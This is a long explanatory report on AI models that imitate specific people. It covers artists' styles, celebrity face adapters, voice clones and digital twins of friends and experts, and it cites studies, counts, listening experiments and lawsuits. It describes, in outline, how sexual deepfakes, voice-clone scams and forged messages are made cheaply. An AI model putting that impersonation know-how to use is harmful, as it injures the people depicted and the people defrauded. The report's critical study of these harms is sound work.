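Glaze's developers responded with a new version designed to resist the methods in the study. However, artists can't update copies that other people have already downloaded, and imitators can keep those copies until a better method comes along. *Light in the darkness* (2025), an announcement from TU Darmstadt, describes how researchers in Germany, Britain and the United States also defeated such protections. By then, people had downloaded Glaze and a related tool called NightShade more than 8.8 million times. Hanna Foerster, the later study's first author, told the University of Cambridge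 that artists who use such tools "are still at risk". Artists who trust the protection may post pictures that they would otherwise have kept offline.

### Counting models of real people

Models of faces are easier to count than models of styles, because uploaders usually label them with the person's name or a tag. For their 2025 study, Hawkins and colleagues collected every model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai between November 2022 and December 2024. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Four fifths were tagged as LoRAs.

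The study's finding that 96% of models target women comes from a smaller set of models depicting real people, which Hawkins and colleagues identified by manually reviewing the names and descriptions of about 15,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the 2,083 models in this set, 2,008 depicted women. In the larger set, 97 of the 100 most downloaded models depicted women.

The estimate that such a model takes 20 images and 15 minutes to make comes from model descriptions and an online tutorial, not from an experiment. Some of the most popular models used about 200 images. The estimate is still plausible, because in 2022 Baio trained a model on 30 photos of himself in about 20 minutes for 40 cents. He used it to make pictures of himself as a viking and a muppet.

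Wagner and Cetinic found that 33,804 of 221,304 adapters on Civitai, or 15.27%, had the site's "person of interest" flag, which marks models of real people. Their study and the one by Hawkins and colleagues cover nearly the same period and must include many of the same files, so adding their totals would count those files twice. The totals differ slightly because Hawkins and colleagues relied on a tag chosen by creators and could include complete models, while Wagner and Cetinic used the site's flag and counted only adapters. Both counts are more believable because two different labels gave such similar totals.

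Many of the models depict the same people. Wagner and Cetinic had three language models identify the subjects from file names and tags, then removed uncertain cases and merged duplicates, which left 8,243 individuals. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men. Identifying people this way only works if they have a public record, so the count would exclude a model of somebody's classmate or former partner. Hawkins and colleagues, however, noticed that some of the "celebrities" were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

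Both counts also miss unlabelled models and files that people share privately. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, a 2026 paper on identifying what an adapter was trained to draw, warns that uploaders may not disclose that a file contains a real person's identity.

A more recent survey, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), found a much lower total of 935 models of real people on eight sites, in data running to May 2026. This doesn't show that these models have disappeared, because the researchers searched by keyword for models openly advertised for purposes that the sites prohibit or restrict. Civitai had banned models of real people a year earlier, so uploaders who wanted to avoid attention had good reason to leave out the words that the search would catch.

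### Sexual images

Some of these models may only ever produce fan art. Of the models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, 14.5% were also tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude". These tags may understate sexual use, because the site banned explicit pictures of real people and creators therefore had a reason to avoid explicit tags. Hawkins and colleagues found descriptions hinting at sexual uses despite the ban. Nobody knows how many images the 15 million downloads produced or what those images showed.

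For the women depicted, sexual images are the most serious danger. According to a 2023 report cited by Wagner and Cetinic, 98% of deepfake videos were pornographic and 99% of the victims were women. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

Wagner and Cetinic write that the consequences for a victim of pornography made without her consent can range from a minor nuisance to suicide or murder, depending on her circumstances and culture. They consider such images a severe violation of dignity whatever the consequences. This injury differs from the one Mengert described, because an illustrator might accept a model of her work in return for payment and credit, but paying a woman afterwards doesn't make up for pornography she never agreed to.

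In these pictures, the adapter supplies the person's appearance, while the underlying model can supply the sexual content. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most popular complete models on Civitai the single-word prompts "woman" and "man". The models mostly drew the women nude and often drew the men in professional clothes. The original Stable Diffusion models also showed gender bias, but less of it. An adapter trained on ordinary photographs can therefore produce sexual images when someone uses it with a base model that tends to produce them.

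### When one photograph is enough

By 2026 people could make a sexual image of someone without training a model on them. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on intimate images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, lists several techniques that alter an existing picture of a real person. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) describe commercial websites that need only one uploaded photo, and open video models that can animate a single picture. They also cite an estimate that people used Grok, xAI's general chatbot, to generate about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

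Cui and colleagues studied a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where people ask strangers to make sexual images of real people. Over 41 days in early 2026 they identified 24,105 such images and videos. People who weren't celebrities appeared in 55.8% of them, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of the increase is because one of the main sites in the earlier research allowed only celebrities. The 55.8% figure is also approximate, since the system that separated celebrities from other people was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Even so, ordinary people are clearly frequent targets on this board.

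However, the custom sexual models that its users share overwhelmingly depict female celebrities. A likely explanation is that thousands of strangers might want a model of the same actress, so somebody makes one, whereas a man who wants images of a colleague needs only a photo of her, which he already has. The videos fit this explanation, since makers typically start from one ordinary picture, and 60.3% of the videos show people who aren't celebrities. But Cui and colleagues didn't trace how each target's images were made, so the link between method and victim remains an inference.

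Demand for adapters hasn't collapsed, which suggests that a single photo can't do everything an adapter does. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most of the bounties Civitai users offered for custom work were for LoRAs, some of real people and others for poses or explicit content. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), another study of 4chan, found that 75% of requests for resources were for tools that people could use to generate images themselves, and that LoRAs and other custom models were prominent among what users shared.

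The bounty study suggests that buyers want something they can use again. A LoRA adapter can produce new images long after the original request, and its owner can pass it on to people who have no photos of the person. The harm is harder to contain than with a photo-editing service because nobody can recall an adapter that people have already downloaded. None of these studies tests whether an adapter gives a better likeness than a current general model working from one good photo.

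The question is just as open for illustrators. The artists who judged the imitations in the Chicago survey saw only the work of trained models, and Hönig and colleagues trained a model for every imitation they tested. A current general model, given a few of Mengert's illustrations in the prompt, might reproduce the same textures and colours that Kalu's model did. If so, Mengert could no longer prevent the imitation by withholding her name and permission, although she could still prevent a public tool that carries her name.

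## Models trained on one person's voice

The usual method of imitating a voice already requires no extra training on that voice. Older text-to-speech systems had a few fixed voices, which companies built from studio recordings of professional actors. King (2026) explains in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that most research systems now take a short recording of any speaker and read text in that speaker's voice. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning. The broader term "voice cloning", which also covers systems trained on the target's recordings, probably comes from a project that made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease.

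### Cloning from a short sample

Many of these systems reduce the recording to a speaker embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that sums up how a voice sounds. A network called a speaker encoder produces the list. Developers typically train such networks on thousands of people, until two recordings of the same person give similar lists whatever the person is saying. If a and b are the embeddings of two recordings, then

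similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the arrows. The similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and it is 1 when the arrows point the same way. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) matched each of 220 speakers with the most similar-sounding other speaker, and the pairs had an average similarity of 0.6.

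The speech model receives the text and the embedding together. It has learned from many people how different kinds of voice pronounce each sound, so it can speak words that the target never recorded. Other systems use the recording itself as context, much as a language model uses samples in a prompt. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish system of this kind that worked best with 20 to 30 seconds of speech. The system skipped 21.9% of the words when it had to continue the recording as if the speaker had kept talking, compared with 1.7% when it only had to follow the voice.

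A short sample records how someone spoke on one occasion, and clones tend to copy that delivery instead of fitting it to the new text, according to *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026). A clone made from a cheerful podcast introduction might read bad news cheerfully. Other systems lose the speaker's peculiarities. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports that two popular systems produced a clean, studio-like voice that was less like the real one than the voice from the paper's own system, though the paper's system got more words wrong.

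### Training on one speaker

A model trained on hours of one person's recordings could learn how their delivery varies, because the recordings contain more moods and situations than a single clip. *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) reports that two general speech models struggled to match a voice from one clip but produced much better speech after fine-tuning on one to three hours of each speaker. The researchers attributed the improvement to prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech) and emotion that the models had already learned from other people. Newer zero-shot models did far better from one clip, so training on a single speaker probably offers less of an advantage than it did.

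Training has also become quick. Saygili and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter in about two minutes, and its voice scored well above the instant clone for similarity to the speaker. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) describes an even smaller change that trains only the speaker embedding, the same idea as textual inversion for images. Purwar and Choudhary (2026) found in *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* that LoRA improved the likeness for every speaker they tested, but could also amplify background noise when the recordings lacked variety.

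Saygili and colleagues, like many developers, calculate similarity scores from embeddings, so a higher score doesn't guarantee that people will hear a better likeness. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) compared eleven models' scores with the judgements of 1,290 listeners. The best model accounted for 61% of the variation in those judgements that any model could have explained. When an artificial voice had a high score, listeners heard the same person less often than the results for real recordings would predict.

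The scores can miss differences in accent. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, cloned 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents, using about 20 seconds of each voice and three cloning services. After the researchers adjusted for variation among each person's own recordings, the embeddings showed no difference between the groups. However, the 67 listeners rated the accented speakers' clones as less like the originals. They also found the clones easier to understand than the real speech, especially for accented speakers, which suggests that the services had reduced the accents.

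### Re-voicing a performance

Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. Someone performs a line, and the system reproduces it in the target's voice. *ProsoCodec* (2026) describes the usual aim as changing the timbre, the characteristic sound of a voice, while keeping the words and prosody of the original performance. This gives the user more control than typing does, because whispers and pauses carry over.

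However, the delivery then comes from the person who supplied the performance. Someone who converts their own speech into a politician's voice will still pause where they normally would, unless they are a good mimic. The *Overview of the Amphion Toolkit (v0.2)* (2025) describes two versions of one system. One changes only the timbre and keeps the performer's emotion and accent. The other also replaces the emotion and accent with the target's, which gives a closer likeness but discards part of the performance that the user may have wanted to keep.

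### What listeners can hear

A voice clone can fail by sounding artificial or by sounding like somebody else, and experiments usually test these separately. Barrington and colleagues tested both. They cloned 220 speakers with the instant cloning service of the voice company ElevenLabs, using only two recorded prompts from each speaker. In one experiment, 304 people listened to pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some clips were AI. The median listener judged a clone and its real speaker to be the same person in 83% of pairs, compared with 100% for two real clips of the same person and 11% for clips of two similar-sounding people.

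Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Tang and Groh's listeners judged a clone and a real recording of the same public figure to be different people 41% of the time. They said the same of two real recordings of the same person 31% of the time, so cloning added only about ten percentage points. They found the task harder than Barrington's listeners did, possibly because the real recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, whereas Barrington's speakers had all used one recording tool.

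In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned voices from about four minutes of speech per person. Fifty listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. In a second experiment, another group judged 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices to be human, but only 39% of the voices that ElevenLabs' software had generated from a chosen age, gender and accent. Copying a real person may therefore make artificial speech more believable, even to people who have never heard that person. But the two kinds of artificial voice came from different tools, which could account for some of the gap. The researchers also removed breaths and other noises from both the real and the artificial speech, and listeners might have used those as clues.

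Better clones may also make people doubt real speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) had 1,768 people try to tell real speech from fake in an online game, with fakes from 138 systems, and compared the results with a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fake speech fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious. That is plausible, but the newer game included real recordings from collections that didn't exist in 2021, and these may have been harder to judge. Accuracy on fakes also varied between systems, and players caught only 61.3% of the speech from commercial services.

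Most of these listeners were strangers to the speaker. Studies disagree about how much knowing the voice helps. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) found that 28 Spanish listeners did about equally well with celebrities whose voices they knew (76.7%) and didn't know (73.9%). In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of themselves and a friend as no more trustworthy, attractive or competent than the real recordings, and sometimes less so, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. Friends apparently notice that something is off, but they may not recognise a fake. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a study in which people who knew a professor correctly recognised the professor's cloned voice only 37% of the time.

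In the Spanish experiment, the kind of speech had a larger effect. Listeners detected 71% of the clones that imitated interviews but only 51% of those that imitated audiobooks, which is close to guessing. Conversation is full of hesitations and unfinished words, which are hard for models to copy. Audiobook narrators avoid them, so they are among the easiest people to imitate.

### Actors replaced by their own recordings

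A client who needs more lines from a voice actor normally has to book and pay for another session. With a voice clone, the client can generate the lines from recordings it already has. Other people can clone the actor's voice from published work. In September 2026 a Tokyo court recognised a right to one's voice in a case about a TikTok account whose AI narrator sounded like the anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda (Associated Press, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, 2026).

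A model of one actor's voice may take work from another actor. Alain Dorval was Sylvester Stallone's French voice for decades, and *An Actor Died. Months Later... His Voice Came Back* (Elmarhar, 2026) describes the return of that voice after his death. This could take work from the French actor who would have succeeded him.

These cases show that replacement happens, but not how common it is or how much income actors have lost. There is less evidence than for books, where researchers have sales data. Some of the work would disappear even without cloning. Saygili and colleagues built their system for telephone assistants and long narration, and its two standard voices don't belong to real people.

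A short sample is probably enough to replace an actor in plain narration. A role with shouting, grief and jokes is harder because a zero-shot clone tends to repeat the mood of its sample. For such a role, a producer would have more reason to train a model on the actor's past work or to convert another performer's acting into the actor's voice. The listening experiments don't settle this because they used short clips, not whole roles.

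### Words the speaker never said

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, a political consultant had paid a magician $150 for the recording, and the magician made it with ElevenLabs, where instant cloning cost as little as $5 a month. The consultant was fined $6 million, and the company that transmitted the calls was fined $1 million.

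The fake message didn't require a specially trained model, because clean recordings of a president are easy to find and the message only had to sound right for 40 seconds. More training might help with an hour-long fake interview, where listeners would have time to notice a flat or repetitive delivery.

Müller and Choong's results suggest another harm to the person imitated. If listeners wrongly reject more than a third of real recordings, a politician may struggle to prove that a real recording is genuine, and a dishonest politician can dismiss an embarrassing one as fake.

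### Fraud against people who know the voice

A cloned voice can fool people who know the real one well. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes staged scam calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a cloned voice and a caller ID that the recipient trusted. The recipients found the calls highly persuasive. The study had only 14 participants, too few to estimate how often a real scam would succeed, and the trusted caller ID may have persuaded them as much as the voice did.

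Laboratory tests may make people look safer than they are. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most use short, neutral clips, without the urgency and emotional appeals of a scam call. Practice offers limited protection. Müller and Choong's game showed players the right answer after every clip, and their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but didn't improve their answers. The participants in the staged calls preferred a simpler defence, a family codeword that a scammer couldn't guess.

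This kind of fraud depends the least on specialised training. Few private people have hours of clean speech online, but many have a short video or a voicemail greeting. The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026) quotes the Save Our Voices campaign's claim that a convincing clone takes about three seconds of audio. Experiments have used longer recordings. Tang and Groh's averaged about 12 seconds, and several others were between 20 seconds and four minutes. Even so, the scammer's main tool is a general model that can clone anybody, so removing every single-person voice model from the internet would hardly reduce this fraud.

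### Voices that performers license

Some performers sell access to their voices. The Associated Press reports that Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey made deals with ElevenLabs in 2025 letting the company replicate their voices. Companies can ask to use Caine's voice through a marketplace of famous voices, while McConaughey wanted a Spanish audio version of his newsletter. Both men were already famous, so their terms are weak evidence of what an unknown narrator could get.

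Some musicians have invited the public to imitate them. In 2021 Holly Herndon released Holly+, a tool that turns uploaded audio into her singing voice. In 2023 Grimes told people they could use her voice in AI songs if they gave her half the royalties. In a song made by voice conversion, the user still supplies the tune and phrasing, so splitting the income makes sense, though it might not for a clone that reads out a script.

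Most performers rely on a union to negotiate terms. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, won rules on digital replicas in its 2023 film and television agreement. A producer must get the performer's consent and provide a reasonably specific description of the planned use. If the performer takes part in making the replica, the producer generally pays for the days the performer would otherwise have worked. The union's 2025 video game agreement also lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike, so a company can't use replicas to keep production going. According to Libnanews' *Répliques numériques à Hollywood* (2026), the 2026 film and television contract treats capturing a face, using the replica and dubbing as separate matters.

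### Whether consent to a recording covers a model

When a model is trained on an actor's voice, its users write the lines later, perhaps years later, so the actor can't read them before agreeing to record, as they could with a script. Agreeing to the recording therefore isn't informed agreement to everything the model could be used to say.

An actor who sells all rights to an advertisement accepts that the client may cut it up and broadcast it again, but editing can only rearrange what the actor said, so the client has to call the actor back for anything new. A voice model removes that need, and a fee meant for one session would end up covering all the later ones. A company might argue that a model is just one more way to reuse a recording. An actor could reasonably sell the right to make one, but only if the contract says so and the price reflects it. Two voice actors raised the issue in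 court when they sued the company Lovo over clones that they said it had made from ordinary recording jobs.

An AI clause in a contract doesn't fully solve the problem if refusing it means losing the job. *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* (Knapp, 2026) reports that more than 900 people signed an open letter against such clauses for child voice actors. *Hasbro Tries To Force Child Actors Into Signing AI Voice Contracts* (Walker, 2026) reports that the company involved is Hasbro and the programme is *Peppa Pig*. Children are an especially hard case because they depend on adults to judge the contract, and a clone could keep playing the part in a six-year-old's voice after the child has grown up and might refuse.

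A contract that only forbids "training AI" on the recordings might not prevent zero-shot cloning, because the user gives a clip to an already trained model and doesn't train anything. To cover this, the contract would have to forbid making a replica by any method.

Even explicit consent has limits. Libnanews gives the example of the game *Fortnite*, which in 2025 introduced a Darth Vader who talked with players in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. Jones's family had approved it, but SAG-AFTRA filed a labour complaint, arguing that the company behind the game had replaced union performers' work without bargaining over it. The family could permit the use of Jones's voice, but could not consent on behalf of the living actors who might otherwise have played the part.

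## Models of experts and private people

In work published in 2023, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and collaborators fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his theories of consciousness. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without discarding bad ones. Participants then saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick out Dennett's.

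Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer from the model's 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. The 98 ordinary participants, who only had to say which answer came from a human philosopher, scored close to chance.

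The experts judged only who wrote each answer, so a model could do well by sounding like Dennett while defending a position he rejected, as long as the difference was subtle. Participants saw no answers from a GPT-3 that hadn't been trained on Dennett's work, so the result doesn't show how much that training contributed. Later studies have mostly imitated private people, whose friends can judge the result, and some test manner and opinion separately.

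### Three minutes with a friend

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built models of 12 people and recruited 114 of their acquaintances for three-minute text chats. In each chat, the acquaintance talked to either a model or the real person, and afterwards judged which it was. Some of the set topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, mainly tested style, while others, such as a favourite holiday, required personal knowledge.

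The team trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on each person's message history. Each training example contained a conversation up to some point and the reply the person had actually sent. To supply facts, the team added a memory system, in which a language model summarises old conversations, combines related summaries and draws out general themes. During a chat, the system picks a relevant theme and follows it back to particular memories. The team gave the prompted models, all from 2024, the same memory system and one hand-picked chat of 15 to 38 messages as a sample of the person's style.

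| Chat partner (models all use the memory system) | Judged to be the real person | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.41% | 2.15 |
| o1, prompted | 12.50% | 3.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25.00% | 3.95 |
| Llama, trained on 500 examples | 25.43% | 4.48 |
| Llama, trained on 4,000 examples | 35.14% | 4.53 |
| Llama, trained on the full history | 44.44% | 4.78 |
| The real person | 70.53% | 2.70 |

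The real people passed in only 70.53% of their own chats, so acquaintances who were looking out for AI rejected the real person nearly three times in ten. The best model passed in 44.44%, which is 26 points short of human performance and should be judged against that rate rather than 100%.

Shi and colleagues write that models trained on only 500 examples could outperform the best prompted models, but their figures give very little support for this. The 500-example model leads Claude by 0.43 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is about 6 points. The model trained on the full history leads Claude by 19 points, more than three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But it was also trained on far more of the person's writing than Claude was given in its prompt, the same imbalance as in the comparison of tuned and prompted imitations of novelists.

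Training on messages accounts for nearly all of the best model's success. Without the memory system, the model still passed in 42.11% of chats. The memory system made it seem more human on personal topics, where its average rating on a seven-point scale rose from 3.50 to 4.17. On general topics the rating fell from 3.48 to 3.19, and the models sometimes inserted remembered details where they didn't belong.

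The prompted models were recognizable because their messages were too polished and enthusiastic. The trained models sounded more natural but changed the subject abruptly, perhaps because real messages often respond to outside events that the model has no access to. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't expose the models, since they denied it, but questions about current events or the other person's surroundings consistently did. A system with web search could now answer questions about current events, but it still couldn't describe the room where the person it imitates is supposedly sitting.

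Acquaintances were more likely to spot the model if they often exchanged texts with the person it imitated. How close they were to that person did not predict whether they spotted it, and even siblings struggled if they rarely exchanged messages. Most participants were computer science students in their early twenties, so other people might be easier to fool.

### Friends and strangers as judges

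Most people who talk to a clone of an expert or a public figure have never met the person. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how friends and strangers judged the same imitations of one person. A volunteer provided 72,652 private messages from about ten years and answered 60 prompts, half of them everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered the same prompts in five ways, using a LoRA adapter, stored messages or both. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years and five strangers who had read a short profile ranked the volunteer's answers against the model's five versions.

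The friends ranked the real answer first more often than any imitation. The strangers significantly preferred the answers of a model that had no adapter and drew only on stored memories. They had never seen how the volunteer texts, so they may have found a full, fluent answer more plausible than a terse real one.

Training mattered more than retrieval in the friends' rankings. They ranked the adapter combined with retrieval above retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons, and above the adapter alone in 61%. The adapter helped mostly with everyday chat, and the stored messages mostly with opinions. For example, when asked about big and small cities, the volunteer chose big ones for their variety of people. The model with only an adapter answered in a tone casual enough for a text message but didn't give the volunteer's opinion: "Ah, that's a tough one. Both have their own appeal!"

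This is a case study with one volunteer and seven friends. The adapter was small, at rank 4, and covered only part of the attention layers, which lowers quality according to Thinking Machines' experiments. A larger adapter might have learned more of the volunteer's opinions. More messages might not help much, since scores for similarity to the volunteer's real answers stopped improving at about eight years of history.

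### A friend as the rival impostor

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, returned to Alan Turing's original 1950 design, in which a judge chats with two hidden players and must work out which is which. In their Personal Imitation Game, the judge knows the target personally, and the target competes with an impostor who is either a mutual friend or a machine. When all the players were human, judges found the real target in 17 of 30 rounds, little better than chance. The players had ten minutes to discuss a set problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules discouraged personal questions unrelated to the problem, which kept the game from being trivial but also removed the best way to identify an impostor.

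The team then imitated the paper's lead author without fine-tuning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received his scores on a personality test, a description of his writing habits, a 2,400-word autobiography and the 50 most relevant pieces of a ten-year message archive. Each call cost about four cents. In ten rounds, the judge unknowingly compared this system with a friend pretending to be the author, and chose the system in seven. In another 20 rounds, judges compared the system with the author himself and chose him in 13.

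Neither result is distinguishable from guessing. To pass the usual 5% threshold, the system would have needed to win nine of its ten rounds against friends, and the author would have needed 15 of his 20 against the system. The study therefore can't show that the system imitates him better than his friends do, or that it is less convincing than he is. It is more informative about whether participants suspected an AI. They believed that all the players were human, and when the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 14 of the 20 said they hadn't suspected it.

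The judges' comments suggest that the system exaggerated the author's manner. One noticed "Yo bruh" three times in the same format, and others thought there were too many emojis. One player called the system incompetent and found its silence suspicious, because the author would have pushed back. The author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party, but the system received the same exchange and made no such reference. Wellyanto and colleagues say their prompt may be partly responsible, since it told the model to stay on topic.

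### Predicting what a person would answer

In a chat test, a model can succeed by doing anything that convinces the judge. A stricter test is to give a person and the model the same questions and compare their answers. Researchers call a model built to answer as a particular person would a digital twin. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng et al., 2025) reports 19 preregistered studies with twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. The researchers gave the people and their twins new tasks and compared the responses on 164 outcomes.

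The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was 0.20. A twin with that correlation accounts for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation between people. The twins did only modestly better than a model that knew nothing about the individual. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins were too rational and tended towards stereotypes.

Other studies have reported better results. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites twins built from two-hour interviews that matched their owners' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 72.8% of the time. When the owners retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. But how often a twin's answers match is a different measure from how well it distinguishes one person from another. If 80% of people answer yes to a question,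 a twin that says yes for everybody is right 80% of the time but can't identify who would say no. Peng and colleagues also warn that earlier tests relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data.

All of these twins were general models with personal information in the prompt, so the weak correlation isn't direct evidence against fine-tuned models. Ye and colleagues tested whether making a twin talk more like its owner improves its judgement. They used recorded video calls of at least 25 minutes between strangers, who afterwards rated how much they had liked each other. They built a twin of each of 710 people from that person's other calls, had the twins of each real pair hold a conversation, and then asked each twin how much it liked its partner.

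The twins' ratings correlated at 0.277 with how much the real pairs liked each other. When the same model read transcripts of the real calls, the correlation was still only 0.321, so the simulated conversations had captured much of what the model could use. However, a simple statistical formula based on questionnaires and each person's past ratings reached 0.330 without any simulation.

The team then tried to personalise the twins' speech with a LoRA adapter trained on all the participants and a steering vector, a list of numbers fitted to one person and added to the model's internal activity. Using both didn't help in the planned test. In a later exploratory round, the correlation fell to 0.129 with the adapter and 0.004 with steering. But twins with the adapter also repeated whole sentences in about 70% of their calls, so the losses may come from bad conversation rather than the personal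 manner itself. Because all the participants shared one adapter, this also wasn't a full test of single-person models.

The plain twins' judgments were also poor. The twins correctly picked which of two people had liked the other more in only 53% to 54% of pairs, no better than chance. When the researchers gave a twin a description of its owner's past ratings of people, its own ratings mostly repeated that pattern instead of adjusting for the conversation it had just had.

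### Advice under an expert's name

People consult an expert for judgement, and these studies suggest that models copy a person's judgement less well than their style. None of the studies tested professional advice from a fine-tuned model, so applying the finding to expert clones is an inference. It is plausible because every sentence an editor has published shows the editor's style, while far fewer passages show the editor choosing between two versions of a paragraph. A new client's draft may not resemble any of those passages, and the model is then likely to give the judgement of the general model it was built on, in the editor's style.

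Users are poorly placed to tell a model's answers from the expert's. Most have never met the expert, and in the study by Guo and colleagues it was strangers who preferred the imitation. Even specialists on Dennett picked the wrong answer about half the time, and people who need advice usually know less about the subject than a specialist.

A general model can edit well, so its advice might still be useful even if the named editor would never have given it. But the name changes how much weight the writer gives that advice. Someone who would question an anonymous chatbot's suggestion to cut a paragraph might accept it under the name of an author they admire.

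In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, which gave paying users comments on their drafts under the names of well-known writers, including the novelist Stephen King and the investigative journalist Julia Angwin. In her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, Angwin alleges that the company used hundreds of people's names without asking or telling them. She learned about it from another journalist's article.

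According to the complaint, the software told users that it was "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and placed short comments such as "Sharpen the opening" beside their text. Clicking a comment brought up a longer suggestion "inspired" by the expert, with a button to insert an example. Superhuman could argue that the word "inspired" showed that the expert hadn't written the comment. Angwin argues that the company designed the tool to make users believe the experts were giving the feedback, or were at least associated with it. She says that she may disagree with advice given in her name, and that a student who gets a bad grade after following it could blame her. These are allegations, not court findings. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists John G. Koeltl, a federal judge in New York, as presiding over the case.

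Angwin also said that the edits attributed to her made sentences "worse, more complex". Grammarly withdrew the tool as the lawsuit began. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the tool had also simulated obscure academics and people who had died. Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised but defended the idea, saying that it could give experts a closer bond with users.

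The complaint alleges that Grammarly analysed Angwin's published work to work out what advice she would give. It doesn't describe a model trained on her alone, and a general model with her name and some of her articles in the prompt could have produced such comments. This kind of false authority therefore doesn't require fine-tuning, although fine-tuning could make it more convincing by matching the expert's style more closely. An expert's consent would allow the company to use the name, but it wouldn't make the advice reflect the expert's views more accurately. Showing users the passage in which the expert gave similar advice would help more, because they could compare the two.

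### Messages in someone else's name

Criminals forged personal messages long before they had AI. Gupta and Ishihara mention the British cases of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which the perpetrators sent text messages in the victims' style to mislead the police. A language model can do this for someone with no talent for mimicry, and for many victims at once. Fraudsters already tailor messages to the recipient. Iofinova and colleagues argue that personalised models add a new danger because the fraudster can also imitate a sender the recipient trusts.

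In one study, people judged more than half of the emails written by models trained on about 75 messages to be genuine, even though the researchers had primed them to be suspicious. Shi and colleagues put the computing cost of training one of their models at under $5. The training text can come from the person's public posts. Hackers have also released large collections of private correspondence, including emails stolen from Sony Pictures.

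Imitation from a small sample is harder. Gupta and Ishihara prompted six models to imitate each target from only three reviews. The program that measured likeness attributed 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's imitations to the target, and no more than 2.5% of any other model's. Under the simpler of two prompts, Gemini's 200 reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples, compared with 58 between different reviews by the same human authors. A second prompt, which described the style in detail and forbade copying, only reduced the matches to 690. A recipient who still has the original messages could detect a forgery from copied sentences, but someone who only half remembers a phrase might find it reassuring.

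Software that verifies authorship may not be a dependable defence against imitation. Gupta and Ishihara cite one study in which such programs resisted imitations that GPT-4o wrote from a prompt, and another in which more elaborate attacks using open models succeeded up to 78% of the time.

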